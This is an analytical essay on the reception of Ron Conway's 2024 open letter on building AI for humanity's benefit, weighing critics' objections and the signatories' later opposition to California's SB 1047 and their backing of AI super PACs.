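The most common complaint was that the letter had no content. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington's Information School, told TechTarget that it made him furious because it was "a nothing letter", like telling people to be good without explaining how. Mowshowitz read it as advice to do good things with AI and not bad ones, which he hoped everyone could agree with. He also quoted a reply to Conway from Max Kesin, who asked what the commitment was "concretely" and said it sounded like "PR junk". Collins, in *Tech giants sign pledge to develop AI "for the good of humanity"*, was sarcastic about another pledge coming a month after Meta, Google, Microsoft and others had agreed to combat deepfakes aimed at elections.

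These critics are right about the text, since the signatories promised almost nothing an outsider could check. Shah also worried that such statements draw attention away from people doing real work on responsible AI. TechTarget's own article is an example. On 5 March, the day after Conway's letter, a group called A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation published a letter asking AI companies for basic protections for AI safety research. Companies could grant or refuse this request, but the article gave the letter only a couple of sentences near the end.

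Sharon Goldman complained in VentureBeat that the letter ignored people's questions about privacy, bias, inequality and accountability, and about AI's effects on the climate, jobs, elections and war. She called it "rather insulting to the public's intelligence". A 2023 Pew Research Center survey supports her claim that the public was worried. It found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in their daily lives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

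Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a parody titled "Build 'AI' for a More Exploitative Future", which VentureBeat quoted. In it she urged people to hand over their data and "acquiesce to more precarious employment" to make "tech barons" richer. The letter's signatories had written that "AI is for all of us", but her parody suggests that the owners of AI companies will take most of the gains and leave other people worse off.

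Mowshowitz thought the letter ignored the risk of extinction and badly understated how important AI would be. People who worry about extinction often disagree with people who worry about data and jobs about which harms deserve attention, but both groups could object to Conway's letter because the signatories named no specific harm.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, criticised the use of an open letter. She told VentureBeat that between 2017 and 2021 workers had used open letters to demand changes from large technology companies, for example to protest against Google's work for the Pentagon. Those workers could not cancel the contract themselves, so they put public pressure on managers who could. In her view, Conway's letter used the same form for "corporate marketing", with companies signalling good intentions while "disavowing their own power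 to simply make these changes".

Her history is selective, because powerful people have also long signed open letters, but her point about power is a good one. Google's employees used "we" to mean people asking Google to act, whereas Google itself signed a letter that calls on "everyone" to act. The main defence of the letter is that some problems need many people to cooperate. For instance, no single company can decide how schools use AI tutors. But OpenAI or Google could have promised to test its own models or publish the results without waiting for anyone else.

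### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's image

Michael Bennett, the Northeastern University adviser, told TechTarget that some people might see the letter as an attempt to repair OpenAI's image after Musk sued the company. He said it felt "a little bit like a PR response from OpenAI's perspective", though he doubted that OpenAI had started the letter.

The letter's timing and subject both fit this suspicion. Musk accused OpenAI of putting profit ahead of humanity, and four days later the company signed the letter, which said it was committed to "a better future for humanity". In a reply to Musk published that week, which Mowshowitz reproduced, OpenAI wrote that it was making its technology "broadly usable in ways that empower people and improve their daily lives". The letter likewise calls on people to "broadly deploy" AI and predicts improvements in "everyone's daily life". Conway also had reasons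 to help OpenAI. His firm invested in it at some point, and when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, Conway publicly took Altman's side.

But the letter probably did not begin as a response to the lawsuit. Conway was already trying to bring the AI companies together in April 2023, almost eleven months before Musk sued. Google and Meta compete with OpenAI and had little reason to rescue its reputation. Several very large companies would also have had only a few days after the lawsuit to approve a text. The similar wording is weak evidence, since OpenAI had described its products that way for years.

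The most likely explanation is that Conway started the letter before the lawsuit and that OpenAI then benefited from it. This is an inference. Dated drafts or invitations could settle the question, but nobody involved appears to have published any.

### A better reputation at no cost

A broader version of the charge, which does not depend on the lawsuit, is that the letter made the whole industry look responsible but required no sacrifice from the signatories.

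The press coverage gives this some support. Finextra wrote that the companies were "pledging to build ethical AI", and TechTarget that they were pledging to build "responsible AI". Finextra also wrote that the letter aimed to ensure "fairness, transparency, and accountability", although none of those words appears in the letter's six paragraphs. The signatories received credit for promises they had not made. But both outlets reported that the letter contained no specific actions, so the companies' reputations may not have gained much.

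The best defence of the letter is that a statement all competitors can sign must be general. The signatories included a website builder, a company that forecasts electricity demand, and investment firms. A promise to test new models before release would not have applied to most of them. Agreement on aims can also come before agreement on rules. In 1992, for example, governments signed a climate convention with a general goal, and five years later, in Kyoto, they negotiated binding emissions limits for rich countries.

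The 1992 climate convention obliged governments to keep meeting and to report their emissions, but Conway's signatories arranged no further meetings or reporting. Whittaker complained at the time that the letter had no clear commitments to measure and report progress. The signatories had not promised a progress report, and a copy of SV Angel's page for the letter from August 2026, almost two and a half years after the release, doesn't contain one.

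The order of events also weakens this defence, because OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta had agreed to more specific commitments at the White House in July 2023, before the letter appeared.

### Bennett's prediction and California's AI bill

Bennett told TechTarget that the letter's significance would "probably grow" over the next two or three weeks and that the letter would probably become part of a broader strategy for the industry. It does not appear to have become more important in those weeks. Most of the coverage dates from the first few days, and later accounts of Conway's political work, such as Transformer's opinion piece of September 2024, do not mention it.

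Many technology companies and investors took the same side that year in a political fight over a California bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February 2024, a month before the letter. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Developers would have had to test whether such a model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, and take steps to reduce those risks. They would also have had to report safety incidents (Fortune, 2024).

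Under the bill, a developer could have been liable if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, but only if the developer's safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) describes these terms and adds that the bill would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Google and OpenAI said its requirements would burden developers, especially those at smaller start-ups, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state government in the first half of 2024, the Los Angeles Times reported, but that sum also covered dozens of other policies. Y Combinator, another signatory of the letter, also campaigned against the bill. Anthropic, which had not signed the letter, came to support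 the bill after legislators adopted some of the company's suggestions, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

In a joint letter published by the trade association NetChoice (2024), opponents raised the serious objection that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". On this view, since a general-purpose model has countless uses, most of them harmless, the state should punish people who use it to commit crimes and leave the developer alone. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that this would not work for the worst dangers. A company cannot take back a model it has released for anyone to download, and a terrorist will not obey rules about its use, so only the developer can act early enough.

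The California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) said the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and would expose companies to liability "regardless of culpability". The complaint about liability is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account of the bill, in which a company that took "reasonable care" would not have been liable.

Conway reportedly lobbied against the bill too, but the evidence is second-hand. Transformer wrote that he "reportedly lobbied hard to kill the bill", and Astral Codex Ten that he "apparently lobbied against" it. Both publications supported the bill, and Astral Codex Ten relied on anonymous sources who had campaigned for it. Conway had access to the governor, Gavin Newsom. The Los Angeles Times named him among the technology investors and executives who each gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall vote. His motive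 is unclear. He may have wanted to protect his investments, or believed that the bill would slow down a useful technology.

Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Mowshowitz did not believe this explanation, because a few weeks earlier Newsom had worried that the bill would have a "chilling effect" on the industry. Newsom had also told the Los Angeles Times that with such a bill "it depends on who the last person on the call was". This remark suggests that lobbying mattered, though not necessarily Conway's. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress had also publicly criticised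 the bill. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

The companies' opposition did not break the promise in Conway's letter, which does not mention regulation, and a company can support a goal but dislike a particular bill. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised the White House that they would test their models, and Transformer argued that SB 1047 would simply have made such promises binding. After the veto, Wiener said that voluntary commitments are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public" (Roll Call, 2024). The episode counts against the defence that a general letter could prepare the way for specific rules, because several of the letter's best-known signatories opposed such rules when California's legislators voted on them in the months after it came out.

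### Leading the Future

In August 2025 Conway backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Other backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI search company Perplexity. According to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025), the network launched with a declared $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reported that it aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter rules. Fortune (2025) wrote that it planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

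Conway was a small donor by the network's standards. The campaign finance tracker Citation Needed lists $50 million from the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna, and $500,000 from Conway, dated 21 October 2025. Conway gave to Think Big, the affiliate that supports Democrats and seeks federal rules that would override stronger state ones. Transformer's *Think Big*, a page in its election database that links to the official filings, lists the same gift. Think Big had raised about $25 million by mid-October 2026, about 2 per cent of it from Conway and nearly all the rest from Leading the Future.

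Conway's choice of Think Big fits his loyalty to the Democratic Party. All the candidates Transformer lists on Think Big's page are Democrats. In August 2024 he had reportedly cut ties with Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, because it planned to support the Republican running against the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown (Gerut, 2024, *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies*).

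Think Big spent more to defeat Alex Bores than it spent on any other candidate. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. By December 2026 Think Big had spent $8.16 million opposing him, more than two-fifths of its election spending. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarised an investigation by The Intercept. His defeat does not show that the spending decided the race, and he told The Intercept that it had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

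The network became more cautious afterwards. AI super PACs put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested races in the general election, according to The Intercept's figures. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributed the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

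Bennett was right that a broader political strategy would emerge, although not all of the industry shared it. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 elections. It traces the approach to the cryptocurrency industry's election spending in the previous few years, which is a more direct model than an open letter. No published source appears to link Leading the Future or the campaign against SB 1047 to Conway's letter.

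After the letter, Conway reportedly fought a bill that would have required companies to reduce AI risks, and then gave $500,000 to a group that works against stricter rules. These actions make the letter's sentence about reducing risks look weaker. They are no evidence that he disbelieved its main message, since a person who wanted everyone to "build, broadly deploy, and use AI" could sincerely oppose laws that he thought would slow it down.
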